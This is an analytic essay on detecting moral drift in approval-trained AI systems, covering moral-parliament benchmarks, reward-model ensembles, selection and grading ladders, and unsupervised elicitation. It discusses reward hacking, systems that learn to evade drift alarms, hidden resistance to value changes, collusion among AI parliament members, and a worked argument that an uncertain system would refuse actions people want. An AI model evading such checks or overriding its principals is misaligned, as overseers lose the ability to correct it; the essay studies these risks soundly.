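Suppose a developer writes 200 dilemmas, scores the options under several moral theories, fixes her credence in each theory, and works out which option a moral parliament would choose. Before approval training, the system's choice matches the parliament's in 160 cases, is more passive in 20, and is more active in 20. After training, it matches in 150 cases, so overall agreement has hardly changed, but it is now more passive in 38 cases and more active in only 12. If departures were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this lopsided towards inaction would occur about once in 6,500 trials.

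She has to fix the credences in advance, because otherwise she could adjust them until the alarm stopped. She also needs the comparison with the earlier version, because the parliament may be wrong, so disagreement with it is not necessarily drift. She should prefer cases where the main decision rules agree. In the clinic example the rules disagreed, so an alarm there might reflect only her choice of rule.

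The test fails if the developer shares the raters' bias. If reluctance to intervene lowers her credence in Theory 1 to 0.1, as in the clinic example, her benchmark may recommend silence. A system trained by equally reluctant raters will then match the benchmark, and the test won't detect the drift.

In the closest published work, by Ecoffet and Lehman, a designer also fixed the agents' credences in moral theories in advance. Those agents used the theories to choose their actions, whereas here the theories are a benchmark for a system that learned its verdicts in some other way.

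### Tracking credences during training

A developer can ask each saved version of a system how likely it thinks various moral theories are, or infer this from its verdicts on cases where the theories disagree. The second method is slower but probably safer, because a system may have learned to profess uncertainty while giving one-sided advice. To measure how widely the credences are spread, she can calculate an effective number of views:

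$$N = e^{-\sum_i C_i \ln C_i}$$

Credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an effective number of views of about 3.0, while 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 give about 1.3. If credences of 0.6 and 0.4 swap places, the effective number of views stays the same, so she should also track each credence separately.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) similarly tracked models' opinions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They put 550 questions to Llama and Qwen models at many points in training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, often very early in that stage. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points when they trained it on WildChat, mostly within the first tenth of that training. A developer who saved only the versions before and after fine-tuning would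 not know when the change happened or which data to examine.

This example also shows how an alarm can mislead. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model became more neutral because the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The model may have learned to be evasive without changing how it would weigh the arguments. Preference training on a standard dataset changed the models less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, but with one training method, support on climate change still rose by 27 points.

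Credences can collapse even when the training data contains both views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers to survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, whose majorities answer differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. On the questions covered in training, all the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. Having the models reason before answering reduced this effect, but the models still learned to favour the more common opinion.

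Two models with the same measured opinions may also differ in how easily those opinions can be changed, which a credence measured at a single point doesn't show. Among Llama models that ended up leaning Republican, an intervention designed to override their preferences flipped 10 per cent of answers in those that were neutral after the first stage of training, but only 2 per cent in those that already leaned Republican by then.

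These studies concern survey opinions, not credences in moral theories, and neither tested whether a new argument justified the change. To test this, a developer could show an earlier version of the system the argument that supposedly explains a collapse in moral uncertainty. If the earlier version's credences barely move, something else in training probably caused the change. But the earlier version may be too weak to follow the argument.

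### Disagreement among reward models

Developers often train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. They can also treat disagreement between the models as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this warning can fail. Suppose there are J reward models, each model's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. In the simplest case:

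$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

For five models with σ² = 1, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two quantities always add up to σ². As the models' errors become more alike, the average becomes less reliable and the disagreement that the developer might have noticed shrinks.

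Real evaluators can make highly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on items with known labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

In *Helping or Herding?*, an older study of training against such a panel, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs usually picked different answers as the best of 16, so their disagreement revealed errors specific to individual models. Averaging five models also gave better results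 than using one.

The averages still had faults that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the models rewarded quality, and contained far fewer numbers when the models rewarded factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a test based on disagreement would have missed them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel's reward for answers to maths problems kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. The researchers could detect this only because the problems had known answers.

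Disagreement can also come from something other than the raters. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values even after training on the same choices. The test can expose this difference. But if all the raters in the vaccine example lean towards omission, every reward model will learn the same leaning, and the test will miss it.

Comparing the reward models with a single panel of experts creates another problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in the panel's judgments look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. If a panel of philosophers wrongly favours acting in some cases, every reward model will appear to favour inaction too much in those cases.

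### Varying features that no credible theory counts

A developer can use her credences in moral theories to identify features that a verdict should not depend on. For each feature, she adds up her credences in all the theories that give it any moral weight. The total is close to 0 for the order in which two options are presented, but might be 0.4 for the difference between acting and omitting. If a feature's total is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01, she could treat any effect it has on the verdict as an error.

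This explains why the test detects yes-no bias but misses omission bias. Under any credible theory, it makes no difference whether a user asks about leaving a call or staying on it, so a verdict that changes with the wording reveals a mistake. If the system judges an act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, a theory with a 0.4 credence may justify this. The developer could add the distinction to her list of irrelevant features, but she would be taking a side in a moral dispute.

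Passing the test is not evidence of good judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue well about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model argued each case from five ethical perspectives, then compared its arguments in pairs, and its preferences became its reward.

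| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places, on ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with both parties to the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to order but no less sycophantic, and it did slightly worse on the fables. It also used "must" and "should" more often, so a user might have mistaken its firmness for better judgement. The same model became more sensitive to order on another task, comparing arguments written by people.

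The study used only one model size and ran each training method once, and language models scored acceptance of the user's framing. Even so, a developer who relied only on order effects would have seen a marked improvement and missed the lack of progress elsewhere.

### A parliament of AI systems

The parliament in the first test is imaginary and only supplies verdicts for comparison. Dale and Saad propose a real parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They want it to guard against evolutionary debunking arguments, which might persuade a powerful system to abandon a value, such as the view that early death is bad. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead the others.

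Dale and Saad propose a small trial but report no results. It would use three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies would receive made-up evidence that natural selection explains why people think early death is bad. They would then vote as a parliament on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

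The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being misled and their errors are independent, all three will be misled in 0.8 per cent of cases. Under a common statistical model of correlated votes, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 9 per cent. Three copies of one language model may well make correlated errors, even if developers fine-tune them to defend different theories. Letting them debate could make their reasoning easier to inspect, but Dale and Saad warn that it could also lead to groupthink or collusion.

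Requiring agreement also makes the parliament favour inaction. Dale and Saad intend this, because they think people can usually correct a failure to act later. They accept that this is not true in settings such as combat and motorway driving. The requirement would also make their parliament a poor check on omission bias, since a single passive member could block an action that all the others rightly supported.

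Members of this parliament don't have votes in proportion to anyone's credences. But Dale and Saad make a separate point that applies to the credence-weighted kind, which is that a debunking argument can change how much weight different values deserve. Suppose a parliament of 100 has 40 delegates for a theory that distinguishes acts from omissions. Someone then argues that people condemn harmful acts only because our ancestors found them easier to punish than omissions. If the developer thinks the argument has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and would give the theory a credence of 0.1 if it did and 0.4 if it didn't, her new credence is:

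$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.31$$

The theory loses nine delegates. Its main rival doesn't necessarily gain them, because the same kind of debunking argument may also weaken that rival. Dale and Saad note that debunking can even give influence to views that once seemed too implausible to consider, because it reduces confidence in the alternatives.

A developer tracking credences should not count a fall from 0.40 to 0.31 as drift if an argument like this caused it. But a system that looks for its own arguments might choose those that support conclusions it already favors, a danger that Dale and Saad call value tampering. The developer should therefore check whether the system looked equally hard for arguments on the other side. Dale and Saad also think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can correct excessive caution later, while a bad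 change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

### What ratings can't distinguish

All these tests face a limit that becomes clear when we try to learn about morality from ratings. Suppose that 60 of 100 independent ratings favour omission, and we start with two views:

- View 1 holds that omission is better, and predicts that 60 per cent of ratings will favour it.
- View 2 holds that acting is better and raters are reliable, and predicts that 40 per cent will favour omission.

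Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the views by how much better one predicted the ratings than the other:

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{40} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}325$$

If both views started with a credence of 0.5, View 2 falls to about 0.0003. But View 3, which holds that acting is better and the raters are biased, also predicts that 60 per cent of ratings will favour omission, so the question is still open.

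| View | Predicted share for omission | Credence before | Credence after 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omission is better | 60% | 0.3333 | 0.4999 |
| 2. Acting is better and raters are reliable | 40% | 0.3333 | 0.0002 |
| 3. Acting is better but raters are biased | 60% | 0.3333 | 0.4999 |

View 3 fits the ratings exactly as well as View 1, so the odds between them never change. The credence that acting is better falls from two thirds to one half and stays there, even after a million ratings with the same split. If View 3 had started at 0.1 and the others at 0.45 each, that credence would have ended at about 0.18. The final figure depends on the starting credences because the ratings have ruled out only View 2.

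Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same difficulty in inferring a person's values from behaviour. Afrin and Shihab prove a version for panels of reward models. If we add an amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. So without outside evidence or further assumptions, neither the average score nor the disagreement between the models can reveal an error they all share.

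To separate View 1 from View 3, we need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. For instance, a researcher could show raters two matched cases in which the same number of children die, one involving an act and the other an omission. She could point out that they judged the cases differently and ask whether they stand by this. Suppose View 1 predicts that 20 per cent of raters will retract their preference for omission, and View 3 predicts 60 per cent. If 25 of 50 raters retract it, that result is about 25,000 times more likely under View 3 than under View 1.

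Most of that factor comes from the assumed predictions. If View 1 had predicted that 40 per cent would retract, the same result would not favour either view. Another view might be that acting is better and that the raters' bias survives reflection. It would predict as few retractions as View 1, so this experiment could not distinguish between them. Retractions are good evidence of what raters endorse on reflection, but weaker evidence of moral facts that everyone might get wrong.

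### Missing views, untestable credences and silent alarms

Bayes' rule divides credence among the views on the list, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 ratings had favoured omission. View 1 would have ended up with far more credence than View 2, even though it predicted a less than one in ten billion chance of a result at least that extreme. A developer should therefore check how well the leading view fits the data, not just whether it fits better than its rivals. She can also reserve some credence for a view she hasn't thought of. But a view that nobody has described makes no predictions and gives its delegates no basis for voting. The possibility of such a view may be a good reason for caution, but she can't use it to work out which option is cautious.

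Moral credences are also hard to score. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In our example, View 2 scores 0.28, while View 1 and View 3 both score 0.24. These scores measure how well each view predicts raters, so they can't show whether a credence of 0.5 in View 1 was reasonable.

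Finally, training a system until an alarm stops may only teach it to avoid setting off the alarm. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a system and half of them drift. Her alarm catches 90 per cent of the drifting versions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Of the 50 versions that pass, 5 have drifted. She then retrains the 50 that failed until they pass too. If this corrects 30 of the 45 drifting versions among them and teaches the other 15 to avoid the alarm, all 100 now pass and 20 have drifted. Retraining has reduced the number of drifted versions from 50 to 20, but the share of passing versions that have drifted has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

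De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not test this directly, since they rewarded the quality of arguments rather than consistency between verdicts. Their result shows, however, that a measure of consistency can improve without better moral judgement. When they gave the untrained model four worked examples designed to improve its answers, only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts depended on order, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases. A developer can keep some tests out of training, but if she uses them to choose which version to release, she will still favour versions that happen to evade them.

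### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends partly on which test raised the alarm. If a verdict changes when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but a collapse of credence might result from a good argument. While the developer investigates, the system could decline to give a verdict, choose an option that several theories find acceptable, or refer the question to people.

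Declining to make a recommendation can reproduce the bias that caused the warning, even though it may seem the safest choice. In the vaccine example, a parent who gets no recommendation may leave her child unvaccinated. If all parents did so, five more children in every 10,000 would die than if they had all vaccinated. A system that has drifted towards omission therefore should not respond to every warning by doing less.

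Hedging works better when there is a reasonable compromise, such as referring the clinic's patient to a doctor. The vaccine case has no obvious compromise, because delaying the vaccine leaves the child unprotected. Hedging also relies on the credences that the developer may now have reason to doubt.

Referring the question to people helps if they see more than the original raters did. They could receive matched cases, the relevant numbers and the best arguments on each side. Asking another group to choose between the same two answers would probably repeat the mistake. Dale and Saad suggest letting people veto some or all of the parliament's decisions, but a veto can only stop an action, so it can't correct a system that wrongly fails to act.

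The developer also has to decide whether to correct the model or go back to an earlier version, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that going back may be easier. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed a model's political lean, however strong it was, but preference training on balanced data left the lean almost unchanged. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could remove it. The lean could also pass to new models trained on the old model's answers, even when none of the training questions asked for opinions. An alarm about one model is therefore a reason to check any model trained on its outputs.

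### Can an uncertain system be fully aligned?

These responses assume that a system can doubt human moral views and still do what people want. Wei Dai, who has written on philosophical problems in AI alignment, argues that the two may conflict. Nobody has settled what morality is, so a philosophically competent system should be uncertain about it and give some credence to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which may differ from what people value. If its philosophical beliefs affect its behaviour, it can't be fully committed to human values, because it thinks serving them might be wrong.

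Suppose people want a system to take some action. The system has a credence of 0.9 that human values determine what it should do, in which case the action is worth 1. It has a credence of 0.1 in a realist view on which the action is a grave wrong, worth −20. The action's expected choiceworthiness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the system should refuse, even though it thinks people are probably right.

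One reply is that people's values already include a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A system that shared this wish would share the uncertainty too. Dale and Saad similarly note that people may want AI systems to take account of debunking arguments. This removes some of the conflict, but not everyone wants a system to revise their moral views. A parent who asks for help following her religion may not want the system to act on its doubts about whether her religion is true.

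Another reply separates what a system believes from what it has authority to do. The system could explain its doubts, recommend a different course and leave the decision to people. Such a system is hard to build. Dale and Saad point out that many sets of values would lead a system to resist changes to those values, and that punishing the resistance developers can see may encourage hidden resistance. Deference also has a moral downside when people are mistaken. In the vaccine example, a deferential system would tell the developer that her raters may be too lenient towards omissions, but if she disagreed, it would keep giving parents the advice she had approved.

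## Checks that do not rest on approval of the verdict

A deferential system's advice is only as good as the views of the people it defers to, so developers need a way to tell when those people have approved the wrong advice. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several checks that don't rely on people's approval of a moral verdict. Each check still uses human judgement at some step, and a bias that raters share can return there.

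### A record of success on other questions

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple principles even when they fit the cases less well. The developers would test all the systems on subjects with external checks, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put moral questions to whichever did best, and trust its answers because of its record.

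The plan assumes that rules which work on checkable questions also work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already know things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Natural selection didn't favor our ancestors for correct philosophy, but it produced a general ability to reason that proved useful for philosophy too.

Astronomers believe that stars that have passed out of view still exist, because the laws they have tested on visible stars give no reason for a star to vanish at that point. The parallel with ethics is not close, because no tested law implies anything about whether a harmful act is worse than an equally harmful omission.

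How much the selection helps depends on how strongly performance on checkable questions correlates with reliability on moral ones. Suppose developers test 100 sets of rules, and both abilities follow bell curves across the systems. On average, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the checkable questions. If the correlation is 0.8, that system should be about 2 standard deviations above the mean on moral questions. At a correlation of 0.3 the advantage is only 0.75 standard deviations, and at 0 there is none. Developers can't measure the correlation without already knowing which moral answers are right. Even if the winner is better than the average system, it probably leans towards omission if all 100 do.

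The plan should work better against some biases than others. A system that neglects numbers will make bad forecasts, and one whose probabilities change with the order of the questions will contradict itself, so both will lose points. A system with omission bias won't lose points for it, because it can forecast exactly how many children will die with and without the vaccine and still advise parents to decline it. Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to be free of the standard human biases. That is plausible for neglect of scale, the example given, but the argument doesn't extend to omission bias.

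Some good habits may also transfer badly. Simple theories often succeed in physics, and a system that learned to prefer simplicity there might reject the distinction between acts and omissions because ethics is simpler without it. It would then recommend the vaccine, as the raters in that example would on reflection. But the same preference would count against keeping promises and against parents' special duties to their children, which most people endorse on reflection.

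Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail because ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions. Developers could add some moral cases to the test, such as whether pointless torture is wrong, and reject any system that misjudges them. This again relies on people approving verdicts, but only ones that hardly anyone disputes. People also have to write the rules of reasoning, choose the test subjects and decide how much each counts.

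Developers could test whether good reasoning transfers between subjects by leaving one checkable subject out of the selection. For example, they could select the system that does best at mathematics and physics, then test it on forecasting. If it is a mediocre forecaster, good reasoning doesn't transfer reliably even between checkable subjects. If it forecasts well, that is encouraging, but ethics may still be different. Developers could also put moral questions to the ten systems with the best records. If the systems have nearly equal records but different moral views, developers can't use the records to decide which view to trust. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best systems, which would reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities but not of errors they share.

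### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well the systems reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each generation to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, although they couldn't have written it themselves.

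Good work is often easier to recognise than to produce, but the usual reason may not apply to moral arguments. A proof is easier to check than to find because each step can be checked against the earlier ones. Graders can check parts of a moral argument this way. Suppose a system argues that a parent should vaccinate her child because the vaccine halves the risk of death, and because she is as responsible for a death she allows as for one she causes. Graders can agree that these premises support the conclusion, but they may dispute the second premise. A grader who marks the argument down for that premise is judging a moral claim, just as someone rating the verdict would be.

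Graders may also be less neutral than they intend. People tend to find an argument stronger when they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. As we saw, the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, so philosophers may be prone to belief bias too.

Whether a shared bias reaches later generations depends on how much of it each generation inherits. Suppose the first philosophers grade arguments for omission 0.4 higher on the earlier reward scale than equally good arguments against it, and each generation multiplies the previous generation's bias by the same factor.

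| Factor per generation | Bias after five generations | How often graders prefer the argument for omission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 73% |

The factor would be below 1 if better reasoners tended to notice the bias and correct it. It could exceed 1 if training a system to earn high grades amplified the bias, as training against a reward model can. Nobody knows which is more likely, and it may vary by bias.

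Developers could test this by planting a bias. They could start a ladder in statistics with graders who reward a common fallacy, then check whether the fifth generation still commits it. If it did, that would suggest a similar bias could persist in ethics, where errors are harder to expose. If the fallacy disappeared, that would be little reassurance about ethics, because later systems might have learned better from textbooks, and no textbook settles the dispute over omissions. In the closest experiment to a single rung in ethics, by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, a model that learned from its own grading of moral arguments became less sensitive to order but no less sycophantic.

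Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of systems and trusting them on questions where they converge. Convergence is stronger evidence the less likely it would be if the systems were wrong. Suppose five lines have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on an answer if their methods track the truth, and only a 10 per cent chance if they don't. Agreement then raises our credence that the methods work from 0.5 to 0.89. But if all five learned from similar text and started with philosophers who share a bias, they might agree 70 per cent of the time even if their methods don't work. Agreement would then raise our credence only from 0.5 to 0.53.

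Convergence is therefore most convincing when the ladders have very different starting points. If one ladder started with philosophers who think the distinction between acts and omissions is fundamental, another started with philosophers who reject it, and both reached the same view, a shared starting bias would be a poor explanation. Even then, both panels might have rewarded something unrelated to truth, such as tidiness.

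Divergence is a clearer sign of trouble. If the ladders end with incompatible views and equally high grades, either at least one of the views is wrong or the question has no single answer. Bentham's Bulldog admits this could happen, because an ideal follower of Kant may be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian.

### Keeping plausibility as a test

Developers would still train systems to produce what philosophers find convincing, at least on the lower rungs of the ladder. Wei Dai argues against training for plausibility at all. Dai would prefer to train a system another way and find an independent reason to think it competent at philosophy. People would then use plausibility only to detect errors.

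Dai's reason is that people who start out confused can find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path their thinking takes. Analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have all convinced intelligent people who spent their lives studying them. A system trained to sound plausible might therefore lead its audience to any of several incompatible philosophies, and the audience would be satisfied with whichever one it reached. The order effects described earlier may be a small example of this.

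Training a system for plausibility would also spoil plausibility as a test, just as retraining a system until a drift alarm stops may only teach it to avoid setting off the alarm. If people came to find the system's wrong answers as plausible as its right ones, they could no longer use plausibility to tell them apart.

A respondent asked Dai how else developers could train such a system, and argued that the alternatives mostly rely on plausibility. A system trained to imitate human philosophers would be copying work that people selected partly because it seemed plausible. Consistency checks test one kind of plausibility. Developers could also reward a system in an environment where good philosophy is useful, but nobody knows what such an environment would look like. Even if a system became competent there, it might not give people its honest conclusions.

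Dai found the last idea interesting and suggested trying many environments to see whether any produce something like philosophy. Ideally, Dai would like researchers to first understand what philosophy is and how people make progress in it, and then design the training accordingly. The respondent seems right that developers will at some point have to rely on their own judgment. But it matters whether they do so once, when choosing a method, or millions of times while a system learns to satisfy them.

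In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai explains why this competence may be hard to train by comparing philosophy with drawing hands, which early image generators did badly. Both were hard partly because high-quality examples made up little of the training data. But anyone can see when a generated hand has six fingers, and developers can photograph more hands. People find it harder to produce good philosophy or to judge a system's attempts at it. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect if easy feedback makes the difference.

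A sceptical commenter expected systems to learn philosophy from the existing literature and human evaluation, and thought people would notice if a system failed to do so and wouldn't give it power. The commenter also asked why bad philosophy was more worrying than economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but might use new technology to lock in their current values before finding out what was wrong with them. Dai added that AI systems optimised for persuasion might produce bad philosophical arguments that people don't know how to resist. On many of the other questions, Dai claimed only to be uncertain, and considered that uncertainty a reason for concern.

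People who judge arguments by their plausibility can miss errors that their own biases cause. Raters who favour omission over action may reject a sound argument for vaccinating and accept a poor one against it. Many people once found the moral case against slavery implausible, so an answer that seems wrong may be an error or a discovery. To test the claim about paths, researchers could train two copies of a model to convince readers from different philosophical traditions. If both succeeded but reached incompatible views, high plausibility could not show that either was right.

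### Eliciting moral judgements through consistency

Another approach uses no human labels in training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, for models that have only learned to predict text. Given a set of unlabelled statements, it looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

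$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I(D)$$

Here x_i is a statement and y_i its label. P is the probability the model gives to that label after seeing all the other statements with their labels, so the sum is high when the labels are easy to predict from one another. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The number α, which usually starts at 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

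There are far too many possible labellings to try them all. The algorithm typically begins with eight statements labelled at random. It repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, though less and less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from bad early guesses. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

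There is some evidence that this can bring out knowledge that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues used a task with known answers, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while a model using ICM was right about 80 per cent, as often as one trained on the correct labels.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2. Their first dataset was a sample of 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of crowd judgements used to train Delphi. The ICM labels matched at least 81 per cent of the human labels for every model, whereas the smaller Llama did little better than chance when prompted directly.

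The second dataset was ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five parts, with 1,024 items from each according to their table, although their text gives a total of 2,024. The results they report include:

| Part of ETHICS | Model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
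| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | About 58% | 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | Below 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

ICM also did better than chat versions of the models, but on ETHICS it did not beat fine-tuning on human labels. The utilitarian items mostly compare how pleasant two short episodes are, so the low scores on them are little evidence about difficult trade-offs.

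The third dataset combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, for a total of 8,094 statements. A model fails when it doesn't affirm a right. The average failure rate was 12 per cent for the pretrained models, 10 per cent for the chat versions and 4 per cent with ICM. Some failures may not reflect prejudice. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing how the country treats them. All the models failed less often when the statements said that people *should* have a right.

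The evaluation still depends on human judgement. The right answers in the first two datasets are the answers people gave, and ETHICS excludes items on which its raters disagreed. High accuracy therefore means that the models matched the common view where there is one. A model that had corrected a bias shared by the raters would have scored lower. ETHICS had also been public for years when these models were trained, so their training data may have included some of its answers. Wen and colleagues argue that such exposure can't explain all the results on their own benchmarks.

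ICM can find only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. An unwanted concept may also be more prominent than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested several related methods, including a variant of ICM that needs less compute. When each maths problem included a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than whether the statements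 were true.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but every method that had no correct labels for the maths or the politics was about as confident on the political claims as on the maths. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, but warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

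Checking for consistency does not protect against a consistent omission bias. Suppose a developer gives ICM 100 matched choices between acting and not acting. Suppose also that the model predicts each label from the others with a probability of 0.8 if the labels always favour fewer deaths, and 0.9 if they always favour not acting. Neither labelling contains a contradiction. With α at 50, the first scores about −1,116 and the second about −527. ICM would select the second because its pattern is easier for the model to predict, whatever the merits of the view.

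People also write the statements and choose the contradiction rule, and they wrote the text the model learned its concepts from. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a system should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended. ICM would then apply the principles to thousands of pairs of answers in place of people.

### Reasoning that people would endorse on reflection

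Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that AI systems should reason about philosophical questions in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. This standard doesn't require objective moral truth, and Carlsmith leaves open whether any exists. For example, people disagree about whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to pigs, but we may still care whether a system extends them in our way or in some alien one. Teaching a system to do this may be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

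He cares about this mainly because AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations people have never faced. Manipulation is his most urgent example. A system that predicts people's reactions much better than people do would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always ask them, because they may not understand the situation or there may be no time. And if it knows that people will answer A to one wording of the question and B to another, it can't ask without steering the answer.

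Carlsmith separates the ability to reason in this way from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability by default, since they will understand human philosophy better than we do. Getting them to use it is harder, and for this he suggests training on excellent examples, particularly of people applying a principle to a new case in practice, and using AI systems to help people evaluate reasoning beyond their own level. He would also let systems reflect on their values in a contained setting to see what they conclude, and use tools that show how they reach their conclusions.

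Dai raised five objections in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. Carlsmith had not replied there by April 2026, but parts of the essay are relevant to each objection.

| Dai's objection | What the essay offers in reply |
|---|---|
| Human feedback on philosophy is slow, expensive and has no trustworthy final basis | Philosophy may be uniquely hard to evaluate, but developers can first build safe systems for easier work and use their help |
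| Human evaluations are unsafe when a superhuman system optimises against them | Concepts need to withstand only as much optimisation as a system really applies, and a system can be honest without trying to maximise honesty |
| Methods that use AI to help people supervise AI have been disappointing | Developers also have examples, experiments and tools for inspecting how systems reason |
| Systems may seem competent while missing important parts of human philosophy | The ability should come eventually, but developers may need to work at getting it early |
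| Much human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much | "Whose philosophy?" is like "whose values?", a question on which Carlsmith takes no firm stand |

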